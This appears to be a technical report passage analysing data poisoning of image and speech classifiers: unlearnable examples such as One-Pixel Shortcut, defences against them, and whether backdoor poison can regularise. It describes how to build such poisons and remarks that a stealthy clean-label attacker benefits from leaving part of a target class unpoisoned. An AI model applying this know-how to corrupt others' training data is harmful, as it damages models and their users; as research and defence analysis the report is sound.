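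The owner of a photo collection can add faint patterns to the images before publishing them, so that classifiers trained on scraped copies are useless. The altered images are called unlearnable examples. Publishing them amounts to an availability attack that uses clean-label poisoning at a poison rate of 100%.

### Gradient descent with two features

Logistic regression with two inputs shows how an easy pattern reduces a model's reliance on a useful feature. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the useful feature equals $y$ in every image. The second input is the brightness of one pixel. In clean images, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to the class. In the training images, somebody has set it to $5y$.

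With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, every training image has the same margin, $m=w_1+5w_2$. A gradient descent step of size η changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_1=\eta\,g,\qquad \Delta w_2=5\,\eta\,g,\qquad g=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

The factor $g$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model fits the training images better. The table shows the result for η = 0.1 with both weights starting at zero. The last column gives the useful weight after the same training on images without the pattern.

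| Steps | Useful weight $w_1$ | Pattern weight $w_2$ | Factor $g$ | $w_1$ without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.51 | 0.0004 | 4.57 |

Both weights grow from the first step, but the pattern contributes 25 times as much to the margin because its weight is five times as large and multiplies an input five times as large. The pattern so accounts for nearly all of the early improvement. After ten steps, the model fits the training images well, $g$ is close to zero, and the useful weight almost stops growing. After 1,000 steps, the useful weight is one-fifteenth of what it would be without the pattern.

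Accuracy falls because the pixel varies in clean images and the classifier multiplies that variation by 1.51. The probability of a correct answer is $\Phi(w_1/w_2)=\Phi(0.2)$, or 57.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the pixel were always zero in clean images, like the dark corner of an MNIST digit, the small weight on the useful feature would not reduce accuracy, because the score would be $0.30\,y$, which always has the right sign. More training doesn't help, because the ratio of the weights stays at 1 to 5. Training without the pattern would leave $w_2$ near zero and give 100% accuracy.

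Deep networks have a further problem because they must learn the useful feature, which logistic regression is given as an input. If the gradient is near zero, the filters needed to compute that feature may stay close to their random starting values.

### One-Pixel Shortcut

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, showed that a single pixel per image is enough. For each class they searched for a position and a colour, then gave every training image of that class the chosen colour at the chosen position. They considered only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 positions, so there are 8,192 candidates per class. If $d(x)$ is the distance between a candidate colour and the original pixel of image $x$, the search picks the candidate with the highest value of

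$$\frac{\text{mean of } d(x) \text{ over the class}}{\text{variance of } d(x) \text{ over the class}} .$$

A high value means that the change is large and about equally large in every image of the class. The search takes about 30 seconds and doesn't involve a neural network. The networks below then trained on the altered images, with these clean accuracies:

| Dataset and network | Clean training set | One pixel changed per image |
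|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer CVT-7-4 | 87.46% | 18.21% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98% | 17.95% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), ResNet-18 | 76.18% | 9.68% |
| ImageNet (100 classes), ResNet-50 | 64.26% | 10.38% |
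| ImageNet (100 classes), DenseNet-121 | 75.14% | 11.48% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time, so DenseNet-121 learned almost nothing that works on clean images. The ImageNet accuracies are similar, but guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time, so those networks did learn something about the photographs.

The altered training images still contain the useful information, since a ResNet-18 that Wu and colleagues trained on clean data classified 99.52% of them correctly. Spare capacity doesn't prevent the collapse in clean accuracy, which stayed between 14.74% and 21.75% for networks with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, with no clear trend. In Manoj and Blum's theory, a large model can fit a trigger and still classify clean inputs correctly, but here nothing in the training loss requires correct answers on clean inputs.

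Clean accuracy depends heavily on the choice of pixel. When Wu and colleagues chose the position and colour for each class at random, mean clean accuracy over ten runs was 50.67%, with a spread of 11.29 points. Keeping the searched position but using random colours gave 46.22%. Keeping one colour per class but moving the pixel around gave 85.34%, probably because a coloured dot is harder for convolutional networks to use when its position varies.

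Cutout, a training technique that blanks out a random square of each image, raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the altered data from 15.56% to 61.68%. When the square covers the altered pixel, the network must use something else to fit that image. RandAugment, which applies random distortions such as shifts and colour changes, gave 71.18%, and the two together gave 79.70%. Cutout helps less when more pixels are altered, and with four per image, accuracy reached only 20.15%.

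Adversarial training had no such benefit. This method makes the small changes to each training image that most increase the network's loss, so that the network learns not to depend on faint details. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and clean accuracy was 11.08%. Changes that small cannot hide the pixel. In *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) found that the largest change to any colour value in a One-Pixel Shortcut image averaged 0.68.

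The result is different if adversarial training can concentrate its changes in one place. Wu and colleagues also limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each value. Clean accuracy was 43.26% with a limit of 0.5 and 73.70% with a limit of 2, about the same as the 73.45% this severe training gives on unaltered images. Kim and Sandoval-Segura put the average length of the One-Pixel change at 1.07, so a limit of 2 is usually enough to undo it. Together with the Cutout results, this is good evidence that the pixel itself causes the collapse.

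### Matched, mismatched and random patterns

A direct test for a shortcut is to add the patterns to three copies of the test set. Each image gets the pattern of its own class in the first copy, the pattern of a different class in the second, and a randomly chosen pattern in the third. A network that uses only the pattern will score 100%, 0% and $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, while one that ignores the pattern will have the same accuracy on all three.

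Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran this test on CIFAR-10, where $1/K$ is 10%. Besides One-Pixel Shortcut, they tested a dataset with a different blur for each class, one with textures in which each pixel depends on its neighbours (autoregressive patterns), and one with a grid of faintly coloured patches.

| Pattern on the test image | One pixel | Blur | Autoregressive | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 86.33% | 93.17% | 100% | 99.99% |
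| Belongs to another class | 0.86% | 6.38% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Random | 12.41% | 14.88% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

In these results, the networks rely almost entirely on the shortcut. If the pattern determines a share $f$ of the predictions and the network is right on a share $a$ of the rest, the matched score is $f+(1-f)a$ and the mismatched score is $(1-f)a$. The difference is $f$, which is about 85% for One-Pixel Shortcut and 100% for the autoregressive patterns.

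Wu and colleagues did a similar test by moving each training image's change onto a different image. Their network predicted the pattern's label in 72.43% of cases, compared with 9.82% for a network trained on clean data. The moved change often fails to reproduce the original colour, which may be why the first figure isn't higher. For example, turning a pixel of brightness 0.4 white adds 0.6, but adding 0.6 to a pixel of brightness 0.1 gives only 0.7. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) extends the test to patterns shown without any image, and concludes that the networks had learned the patterns rather than the original images.

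The test shows only that the pattern decides the prediction when it is present, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. The network may still have useful features that it relies on when the pattern is absent, like an ordinary backdoored network, which still classifies clean images well. Low clean accuracy is therefore also necessary evidence, but even that doesn't prove that the network contains no useful features.

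### Useful features learned despite the pattern

Networks trained on unlearnable data often learn useful features, especially early in training. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18's training accuracy rose sharply after the third pass over such data, while its test accuracy fell significantly. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) tracks the weights of a small linear classifier during training on One-Pixel Shortcut data with 12 inputs and ten classes. The weights first approached the solution that clean data would give, then drifted away from it. Choosing an early checkpoint might therefore recover some accuracy.

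The two-feature example doesn't reproduce this early peak because the ratio of its weights never changes. Real images contain many useful features, and some are presumably easy enough to learn alongside the pattern before the gradient fades.

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) measured how much useful information the internal representation contains. They trained ResNet-18 on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the network after every pass through the data. They froze each saved network, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on 5,000 clean images. If the frozen layers had learned nothing useful, the new layer would do no better than one fitted on a network with random weights, which reached 35.97% accuracy.

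| Training data | Best clean accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Faint noise that minimises training error, one pattern per class | 34.09% |
| One-Pixel Shortcut | 47.70% |
| Autoregressive patterns | 58.73% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79% |
| Noise that maximises a network's error | 69.99% |

Features learned from six of the eleven datasets scored at least 10 points higher than random weights. With random class patterns, the best features came from an early checkpoint. Further training damaged them, and the network's own clean accuracy later fell to chance. With error-maximising noise, the features kept improving throughout training, although clean accuracy stayed low. This noise resembles the features that networks normally use to classify images, so fitting it also trains useful features.

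For One-Pixel Shortcut, the objection is only partly right. The network did learn useful features, but a new last layer raised accuracy to only 47.70%, even at the best of 60 checkpoints, compared with 94.37% for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' normally trained network. Most of the loss therefore comes from the representation rather than from how the last layer uses it.

Data that yields low accuracy on one task can also still be useful for others. When Ye and colleagues trained networks to do several tasks at once on a dataset of indoor scenes, existing unlearnable patterns did little harm, and the data remained useful for tasks such as dividing an image into regions. A pattern that predicts a scene's class does not predict where the image's regions begin and end.

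The linear account of shortcuts is also limited, because a pattern can act as a shortcut for a deep network even when a linear classifier can't easily fit it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that logistic regression could fit only 39.58% of the autoregressive patterns, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Yet ResNet-18's clean accuracy after training on those patterns was just 13.77%.

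Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, report that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 data still reach over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks can fall to 10%. They propose that the patterns work by reducing the mutual information between a network's representations of clean and altered images, or how well one can be predicted from the other. Across the datasets they compared, larger reductions generally went with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78), but this doesn't show whether the reduction causes the loss.

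### How well unlearnable data hold up

One-Pixel Shortcut offers little protection against someone who knows how it works. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the altered images, and its weights revealed the changed pixels. They used orthogonal projection to remove the directions of those weights from every image, then trained ResNet-18 on the projected images. Clean accuracy rose from 15.35% to 87.94%, close to the 90.16% achieved by training on clean images projected the same way.

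The most recent broad comparison is by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*. They tested twelve existing methods and their own, DUNE, against seven defences, with three seeds each. DUNE combines faint changes to individual pixels with a slight tint for each class. The table gives clean accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | One-Pixel Shortcut | DUNE |
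|---|---|---|
| None | 25.32% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 40.28% | 24.96% |
| Adversarial augmentation | 46.55% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.98% | 12.81% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 27.33% | 10.18% |
| JPEG compression | 80.87% | 28.88% |
| Purification with a diffusion model (ECLIPSE) | 61.47% | 57.49% |
| Random transformation of the image (COIN) | 79.09% | 19.21% |

JPEG compression, which anyone can apply, brought accuracy on clean inputs to between 79% and 82% for eleven of the twelve older methods. DUNE resisted each defence used alone better than One-Pixel Shortcut did. It was weaker against combinations of defences, and evening out the colours of each image before compressing it brought accuracy to 67.97%.

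The figure of 40.28% for adversarial training conflicts with earlier results. Wu and colleagues measured 11.08%, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues 11.77%. Wang and colleagues trained for 80 passes and Wu and colleagues for 200, but any other difference in setup could also explain the disagreement. The gap is far larger than the 1.65-point spread between Wang and colleagues' own runs, so a small spread across seeds doesn't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same number.

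Pretraining weakens many unlearnable datasets even without a special defence. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a ResNet-18 with random starting weights to one pretrained on ImageNet. Across six existing methods for making CIFAR-10 unlearnable, clean accuracy was between 10.67% and 41.34% with random starting weights and between 23.17% and 82.72% with pretraining. The pretrained network reached 84.10% when trained on clean data. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the pretrained layers were replaced with random ones.

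The two-feature example behaves the same way. Clean training gives the useful feature a weight of 4.57. Another 1,000 steps on patterned images then raise the pattern weight only to about 0.64. The useful weight remains seven times larger, and clean accuracy stays at practically 100%. The pattern causes the most damage when the model hasn't learned the useful feature yet.

Pretraining doesn't always protect clean accuracy. Li and colleagues designed new patterns that push a pretrained network towards wrong classes, and its clean accuracy with these patterns was 14.40%. They did not test One-Pixel Shortcut. Wu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 and then on One-Pixel data still performed badly on clean images, but they don't give its accuracy. Li and colleagues used a low learning rate of 0.001, which may have helped their networks keep what they had learned in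 pretraining.

### From every image to a few percent

The collapse depends on nearly all the training images carrying a pattern. Suppose only a share ρ of the images in the two-feature example carry one, and the rest keep their natural pixel values. Once the model has learned the pattern, almost all of the gradient comes from the unpatterned images, so the useful weight keeps growing at roughly $1-\rho$ times its normal rate. Reaching a given size takes about 100 times as many steps at ρ = 99%, ten times as many at 90%, twice as many at 50%, and 1.05 times as many at 5%.

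The unpatterned images also limit the pattern weight, because their random pixel values add noise to the score. After 1,000 steps, clean accuracy is 57.9% if every image has the pattern (ρ = 100%), about 70% at ρ = 99%, and above 99% at ρ = 90%. At ρ = 5%, the useful weight is only about 1% smaller than without any patterns. Cutout works for much the same reason, since it hides the pixel in some images on every pass.

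Real networks recover less readily than the two-feature example suggests. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that unlearnable datasets require altering a large part of the training set, such as more than half. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a network trained on only the clean half of a training set reached 91.16% accuracy, while adding unlearnable examples reduced this to 69.68%. The two-feature example predicts almost no loss when half the data is clean. But the paper's method is designed to raise the error of even the best possible classifier, so its examples may do harm by blurring the boundaries between classes as well as by offering a shortcut.

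The share of each class that carries the pattern matters, as well as the share of the whole training set. If a dataset has ten equally common classes and every training image of one class carries a pattern, the poison rate is only 10%, but the network can recognise that entire class by its pattern. A network that relies only on the pattern will misclassify clean images of that class, which can lower overall clean accuracy by up to 10 points. If only half of the class carries the pattern, the network must still learn what the other half looks like. A clean-label attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has a good reason to leave some of the target class unpoisoned.

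An ordinary dirty-label backdoor is far from meeting the conditions for a collapse. At a poison rate of 5%, the other 95% of the images carry no trigger, so the network can fit their labels only by learning features that also work on clean inputs. These images include the original images of the target class. The trigger also predicts only one label, so it can't help the network tell the other classes apart. It can replace useful features only on the poisoned images, where those features don't predict the assigned label anyway.

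## Whether poisoned examples can act as regularisation

The causes covered so far either lower clean accuracy or leave it unchanged. A strong trigger can undo some of the harm from wrong labels, but it doesn't make a model more accurate than one trained on the untouched data. Some papers nevertheless report gains. Khan and Abusaqer's results include three, each amounting to between one and three test images, from a single seed. A stronger case comes from speech recognition, where the experimenters repeated each run 15 times and suggested that the poison acts as regularisation.

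In the linear theory, regularisation was a penalty on large weights. The term also covers anything else in training that keeps a model from fitting accidental details of its training set. Those details don't recur in new inputs, so regularisation can raise clean accuracy.

### The ultrasonic-trigger experiment

Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, trained networks to recognise single spoken words from the Speech Commands dataset. They used a ten-word version with 21,312 clips and a 30-word version with 58,252. Their trigger was a 21 kHz tone, too high for people to hear. It lasted from 20 milliseconds to one second and played at the beginning, middle or end of the clip, or in five short pulses spread across it. They labelled poisoned clips "off" in the ten-word version and "on" in the 30-word version.

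The original recordings have 16,000 samples per second, so they cannot contain frequencies above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues resampled them at 44,100 samples per second so they could add the higher-frequency tone. Clean clips therefore contain nothing like the trigger, much as no MNIST digit has a white corner.

The experiments used two convolutional networks (CNNs), one with about 285,000 parameters and one with about 6 million, and an LSTM, which processes a clip in time order, with about 181,000. Each CNN's training set contained 20, 40, 60 or 80 poisoned clips, and the LSTM's contained 40, 80, 120 or 160. The two datasets had about 13,640 and 37,280 training clips, so the poison rates ranged from 0.05% to 1.2%.

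Training used early stopping. It ended when the validation loss had not improved for 20 passes over the data, and the software then restored the weights from the best pass. Choosing a model this way can introduce its own bias. The table shows the clean accuracy of the unpoisoned networks in per cent and the change with poison in percentage points, ordered from the fewest poisoned clips to the most.

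| Network and number of words | Unpoisoned accuracy | Standard error | Change with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, 10 | 90.13 | 0.14 | +0.09 / +0.06 / +0.03 / +0.01 |
| Small CNN, 30 | 87.58 | 0.12 | −0.06 / −0.12 / −0.09 / −0.11 |
| Large CNN, 10 | 95.71 | 0.11 | +0.11 / +0.11 / +0.14 / +0.14 |
| Large CNN, 30 | 95.14 | 0.14 | −0.32 / −0.53 / −0.90 / −1.62 |
| LSTM, 10 | 91.27 | 0.31 | −0.18 / −0.14 / −0.30 / −0.55 |
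| LSTM, 30 | 91.45 | 0.19 | +0.31 / +0.18 / +0.14 / +0.32 |

(The changes, the standard errors and the calculations below are this report's own. They assume that the paper's ± values are standard deviations, over 15 runs for the unpoisoned networks.)

Koffas and colleagues took the CNNs' gains on ten words as a sign that "backdoored data serves as a regularization factor". They added that the differences were small and needed further investigation.

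### The gains compared with chance

The small CNN's best gain, 0.09 points, is less than one standard error of the unpoisoned mean. The LSTM's best gain, 0.32 points, is the largest of the twelve gains in the table and is about 1.7 standard errors. With 15 runs, a difference must reach about 2.1 standard errors to pass the usual 95% test.

Those twelve gains are also not independent, because the four changes in each row are measured against the same unpoisoned mean. If those 15 unpoisoned runs happened to come out slightly low, all four poisoned results would look like gains. There are really only six comparisons, of which three went up and three went down.

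Both CNNs gained accuracy on clean inputs with the ten-word version of the dataset and lost it with the 30-word version, while the LSTM did the opposite. For the CNNs, Koffas and colleagues point out that 30 words are harder to learn. For the LSTM, they suggest that the network made better use of its capacity on ten words. Chance is a simpler explanation of the whole pattern than a separate account for each kind of network.

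Accuracy also appears to vary much less among the poisoned networks, but averaging rather than regularisation probably accounts for nearly all of the difference. The small CNN's spread on ten words drops from 0.53 points without poison to about 0.1 with it, but the poisoned figures pool many different triggers. If their ± values describe the spread of 15-run averages across triggers, they should be about $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ times smaller than the spread of single runs. The expected values are then 0.14 for the small CNN on ten words, and 0.31 and 0.19 for the LSTM on ten and 30 words. The reported values are 0.09 to 0.13, 0.29 to 0.46 and 0.20 to 0.24 respectively.

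It is better to compare the poisoned networks with each other, which avoids the noisy baseline. Eight durations and three positions make at least 24 triggers, so each poisoned mean probably covers at least 360 runs. Clean accuracy was lower with the most poisoned clips than with the fewest in four of the six rows, and higher by 0.03 and 0.01 points in the other two. If the poisoned clips acted as regularisation, adding more of them should have raised clean accuracy further, unless 20 clips already gave the full benefit.

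The largest change in the table is the large CNN's 1.62-point drop in accuracy on 30 words, with a spread of 3.6 points. A few failed runs would explain both numbers. Suppose 1.8% of the runs never learned anything and guessed among the 30 words, while the rest performed normally. The mean would fall by about 1.6 points, and 15-run averages would have a spread of about 3.1. That is six failures in 360 runs. The same calculation for 20 poisoned clips gives only one failure, which weakly suggests that poison made failures more common, but these counts are very small. At a failure rate of 1.8%, 15 unpoisoned runs would show no failures about three times in four, so the unpoisoned network might fail just as often.

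### Label noise that helps

Poison may still regularise in other settings, even though one experiment showed no clear gain. Wrong labels, at least, can improve a network under some conditions. In *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016), each example has a small chance at every training step of getting a random label for that step only. Noise rates of 10 or 20% worked well, which means about 9 or 18% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at each step. On MNIST, the method reduced a small CNN's test error from 0.86% to 0.66%. With only 600 training images, where the network overfitted badly, error fell from 10.92% to 6.38%.

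The labels in a poisoned dataset stay wrong throughout training, and this changes their effect. Suppose a network has memorised some accidental detail of one example, which gives that example a margin $m$ in favour of its correct label. If each step flips the label with probability $p$, the average push on $m$ under the logistic loss is proportional to

$$\frac{1-p}{1+e^{m}}-\frac{p}{1+e^{-m}} .$$

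The push is zero at $m=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, or about 2.2 for $p=10\%$. Above that value, the occasional wrong label lowers $m$ more than the correct labels raise it, so memorisation stops. But a poisoned example has the same wrong label at every step, so no other label counteracts it, and the network has one more label to memorise.

This limit on the margin is only part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues also tried soft labels, which replace each label with a fixed mixture of all the classes and produce the same push on average, but accuracy hardly changed. The randomness from step to step must therefore matter too.

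*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) analyses that randomness mathematically for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches of examples. With label noise, SGD behaves as if the training loss had an extra penalty on sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. The penalty's strength depends on the step size, the batch size and the amount of noise. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes two phases of this kind of training with the squared loss. The network first fits the training data, then drifts among the solutions that fit it perfectly towards one with a lower penalty.

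That drift needs fresh noise, because an example with a fixed wrong label stops affecting the weights once the network has fitted it. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) finds that label noise makes neurons fire less often, but it too redraws the labels at each step. Even fresh noise may add little to ordinary small-batch training. *Shape Matters* (2020) reports that adding label noise to large-batch training can recover the accuracy of small-batch training, so part of the benefit may come from replacing randomness that small batches already provide.

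Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* that label noise can make gradient descent generalise where it would otherwise fail. Each input in their setup has one patch with a useful signal and one with random noise. If the signal is weak enough, ordinary gradient descent memorises the noise and misclassifies at least 24% of new inputs. Flipping some labels at random at each step limits this memorisation but still lets gradient descent learn the signal, which all the examples share. The test error is then at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$, where $C$ is a constant, $d$ the number of values in a patch and $n$ the number of examples.

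Their proof requires a flip rate above $C\log d/\sqrt{mn}$, where $C$ is a sufficiently large constant and $m$ is the number of hidden units. Even with $C=1$, a network with 100 hidden units, 13,640 examples and $d=n^2$ would need about 220 flips at every step. Koffas and colleagues poisoned only 20 to 80 clips for the CNNs and kept their labels fixed throughout training. Their unpoisoned CNNs classified at least 87% of clean clips correctly, so ordinary training was hardly failing.

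Fixed label noise has generally performed poorly as regularisation. Plain label flips lowered clean accuracy in all 18 of Khan and Abusaqer's comparisons. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) calls the effect of label noise on generalisation "debatable" but cites earlier work showing that fitting noisy labels exactly does harm. Koffas and colleagues would have needed 8 to 170 times as many wrong labels, redrawn throughout training, to match the conditions in which *DisturbLabel* helped.

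The LSTM's results on 30 words raise a further problem, because the LSTM had the largest apparent gain but learned the backdoor less readily than the CNNs, even with more poisoned clips. With a short trigger, its attention layer failed to pick out the tone after training on 200 poisoned clips. For a network that has not learned the trigger, the poisoned clips are just fixed label noise.

### Patches that hide part of the input

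Cutout blanks out a random square in training images. If the square covers a cat's head, the label is still "cat", so the network has to learn something from the tail and paws. Altering training examples to make a model less sensitive to such changes is called augmentation. A trigger patch also covers some pixels, so in principle it could have the same effect.

For a trigger patch to act as regularisation, the image's label has to stay correct, because a half-hidden cat labelled "dog" doesn't help the network recognise cats. The patch also has to cover something useful for classification, preferably in different places across images. It has to appear in all the classes too, because if only one class has it, the patch predicts the label and the network may use it as a shortcut.

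Dirty-label poisoning doesn't act as regularisation because it changes the labels. The ultrasonic tone also doesn't hide any speech, since it occupies frequencies that are empty in the recordings.

The small number of poisoned examples also counts against regularisation. Koffas and colleagues' small CNN already used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and adding it had raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Suppose that hiding part of every training clip would add another 3 points, and that the gain is proportional to the number of clips altered. Altering 80 of 13,640 clips would then add 0.02 points, which is less than one more correct answer on the ten-word test set. A few dozen examples could do more only if they were unusually informative, and there is no reason to expect that of arbitrary clips with a tone added.

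Clean-label poisoning is closer to augmentation because it leaves labels unchanged. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports experiments that altered 1,000 to 4,000 CIFAR-10 images of a single class, or 2 to 8% of the training set. One type of trigger was random noise, and another blended in 5 to 25% of an image from a different class. Both resemble ordinary augmentation methods, but clean accuracy fell as the poison rate rose, by about 4% with more than 3,000 altered images. This is probably because the alterations appeared in only one class, covering 80% of it at 4,000 images, so the model could use the trigger as a shortcut for recognising that class.

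### Backdoor smoothing

A third possible mechanism comes from Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*. They measured how often a network changes its prediction when somebody adds random noise to an input $x$. For each input, they made 250 noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and recorded the share $p_k$ that the network assigned to each class $k$. Their measure is the entropy of those shares,

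$$W_\sigma(x)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

If the network gives all 250 copies the same class, $W$ is zero and the network is perfectly smooth around that input. If it classifies 225 copies as shirts and 25 as coats, $W$ is about 0.33 with natural logarithms.

Inputs with a working trigger had lower $W$ than clean inputs, so noise rarely changed the prediction once the trigger was present. The effect was stronger for more successful backdoors, with a correlation of −0.77 between average $W$ and attack success across 17 CIFAR-10 networks. This makes sense, because noise elsewhere in the image should have little effect on a network that bases its decision on the trigger.

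Unlike the other two mechanisms, smoothing doesn't need much poison. Grosse and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training set in most of their experiments, but only about 250 of more than 50,000 examples in one Fashion-MNIST setting. Even in that setting, a statistical test based on $W$ perfectly separated working triggers from patterns that the network had not trained on. That rate, about 0.5%, is within the range of the ultrasonic experiment, although Koffas and colleagues used fewer than 250 poisoned examples.

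However, this smoothing occurs around triggered inputs. Grosse and colleagues compared triggered with clean inputs in the same network. To show that poison regularises, they would have had to compare clean inputs between poisoned and unpoisoned networks. A smooth classifier can also be inaccurate. One that labels every input a shirt has $W=0$ everywhere, and a backdoored network behaves in much the same way on triggered inputs.

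Smoothing doesn't require poisoned training data. Grosse and colleagues used Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for a small pattern that, when added to any image, makes the network predict the same class. The patterns it found produced the same smoothing, including in networks trained only on clean data. The smoothing therefore seems to come from any pattern strong enough to dominate the prediction.

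In their paper, the backdoored Fashion-MNIST networks were about 90% accurate on clean images, while the networks they used to calibrate $W$ were about 88% accurate. This difference can't be attributed to poisoning alone, because the backdoored networks were also larger, with 64 filters in the first layer instead of 32 and two layers of 500 neurons instead of one of 50.

### Later experiments

*Going In Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, is the closest thing to a replication. It used the 30-word dataset, the same three network designs and the same patience of 20. The researchers trained 432 poisoned networks and 12 unpoisoned ones, with four runs per setting and poison rates up to 1%. Their triggers were guitar effects such as pitch shift, distortion and chorus, applied to the whole clip.

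These triggers are more likely than an inaudible tone to work as augmentation, because they alter the speech itself. They alter it enough that listeners' accuracy fell from 95% on the original clips to between 45% and 89%, depending on the effect. Half of the settings were also clean-label. Even so, the networks' average F1 score, which combines how many of a word's clips a network finds with how often it is right when it predicts that word, fell by 0.24 points. The largest drop was 4.87 points, and 23 of the 432 networks lost more than 2.

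With four unpoisoned runs per network, the average baseline has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so the average loss could be due to chance. A general gain of 0.3 points, like the LSTM's in the earlier experiment, would be almost three standard errors from this result. But the average covers all three networks and both kinds of labelling, so accuracy could still have risen for one network or one kind of labelling.

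Image networks show no gains either. In Abad and colleagues' *SoK*, 44 of the 48 average accuracies with poison were below the unpoisoned average. The other four depend on VGG's unreliable baseline on MNIST, the same weakness as in the ultrasonic results.

Much higher poisoning ratios don't improve clean accuracy either. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) uses synthetic speech as the trigger, with poisoning ratios of up to 0.6. Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, average clean accuracy fell from 86.99% to 84.63%, and one network dropped from 77.1% to 67.6%. At still higher ratios, clean accuracy fell sharply. No later study of speech or images seems to have found a gain with enough unpoisoned runs to rule out chance.

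## Early stopping and other effects of the training procedure

Poisoned and unpoisoned networks can differ in clean accuracy because their training differed in something other than the data. Koffas and colleagues, for example, trained each network until its validation loss stopped improving, so their poisoned and unpoisoned networks may have trained for different lengths of time. Changing only the training examples can still affect when training stops, which saved version of the network the software keeps, and how large each update is. The size of these effects depends partly on how early the network learns the trigger.

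### How early a network learns the trigger

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tracked the training loss on clean and triggered examples separately. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small image network, WideResNet-16-1, on each poisoned set. In the first few passes over the data, the loss fell faster on triggered examples than on clean ones for all nine attacks. For six of them, the loss on triggered examples was almost zero after two passes. It fell more slowly for SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and for FC and LBA, two attacks that work on the network's internal representation. The loss fell faster for more successful attacks, and the network learned the simple BadNets patch faster when the poison rate was higher.

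A linear model suggests why. At the start of training, gradient descent uses a pattern to fit examples at a speed proportional to the share of examples that contain the pattern, multiplied by the square of the pattern's size. For a trigger of size 3 in 5% of the examples, this product is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. For a useful feature of size 1 in 1% of the examples, it is 0.01, which is 45 times smaller. For an accidental detail of size 3 in only one of 10,000 examples, it is 0.0009. The model therefore learns the trigger first, then the useful feature, and the accidental detail last. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why they learn a trigger faster when it is stronger or the poison rate is higher.

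The network learns triggered examples faster than clean ones, but this gap shrinks as training continues. Li and colleagues examined the 1% of CIFAR-10 training examples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training. Only 26% of them carried the trigger, compared with 10% of the whole training set. By then, the network had fitted many clean examples just as well.

In their later *BackdoorBench* analysis, Wu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with three attacks and several poison rates and trigger strengths. They confirmed that the network learned triggered examples faster than clean ones in most cases. In some BadNets runs, however, the loss fell more slowly on triggered examples, although the backdoor worked well on test images. Wu and colleagues think that random changes to the training images sometimes cut off the small trigger patch, leaving just an image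 with a wrong label. This would also explain why Li and colleagues, who trained without these random changes, saw no such exception.

Wu and colleagues found another exception in a clean-label attack. They used Li and colleagues' method to select the 500 examples with the lowest loss. All 500 carried the trigger at a poison rate of 10%, but none did at 5%. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a 10% rate puts the trigger on the entire target class, while a 5% rate puts it on half.

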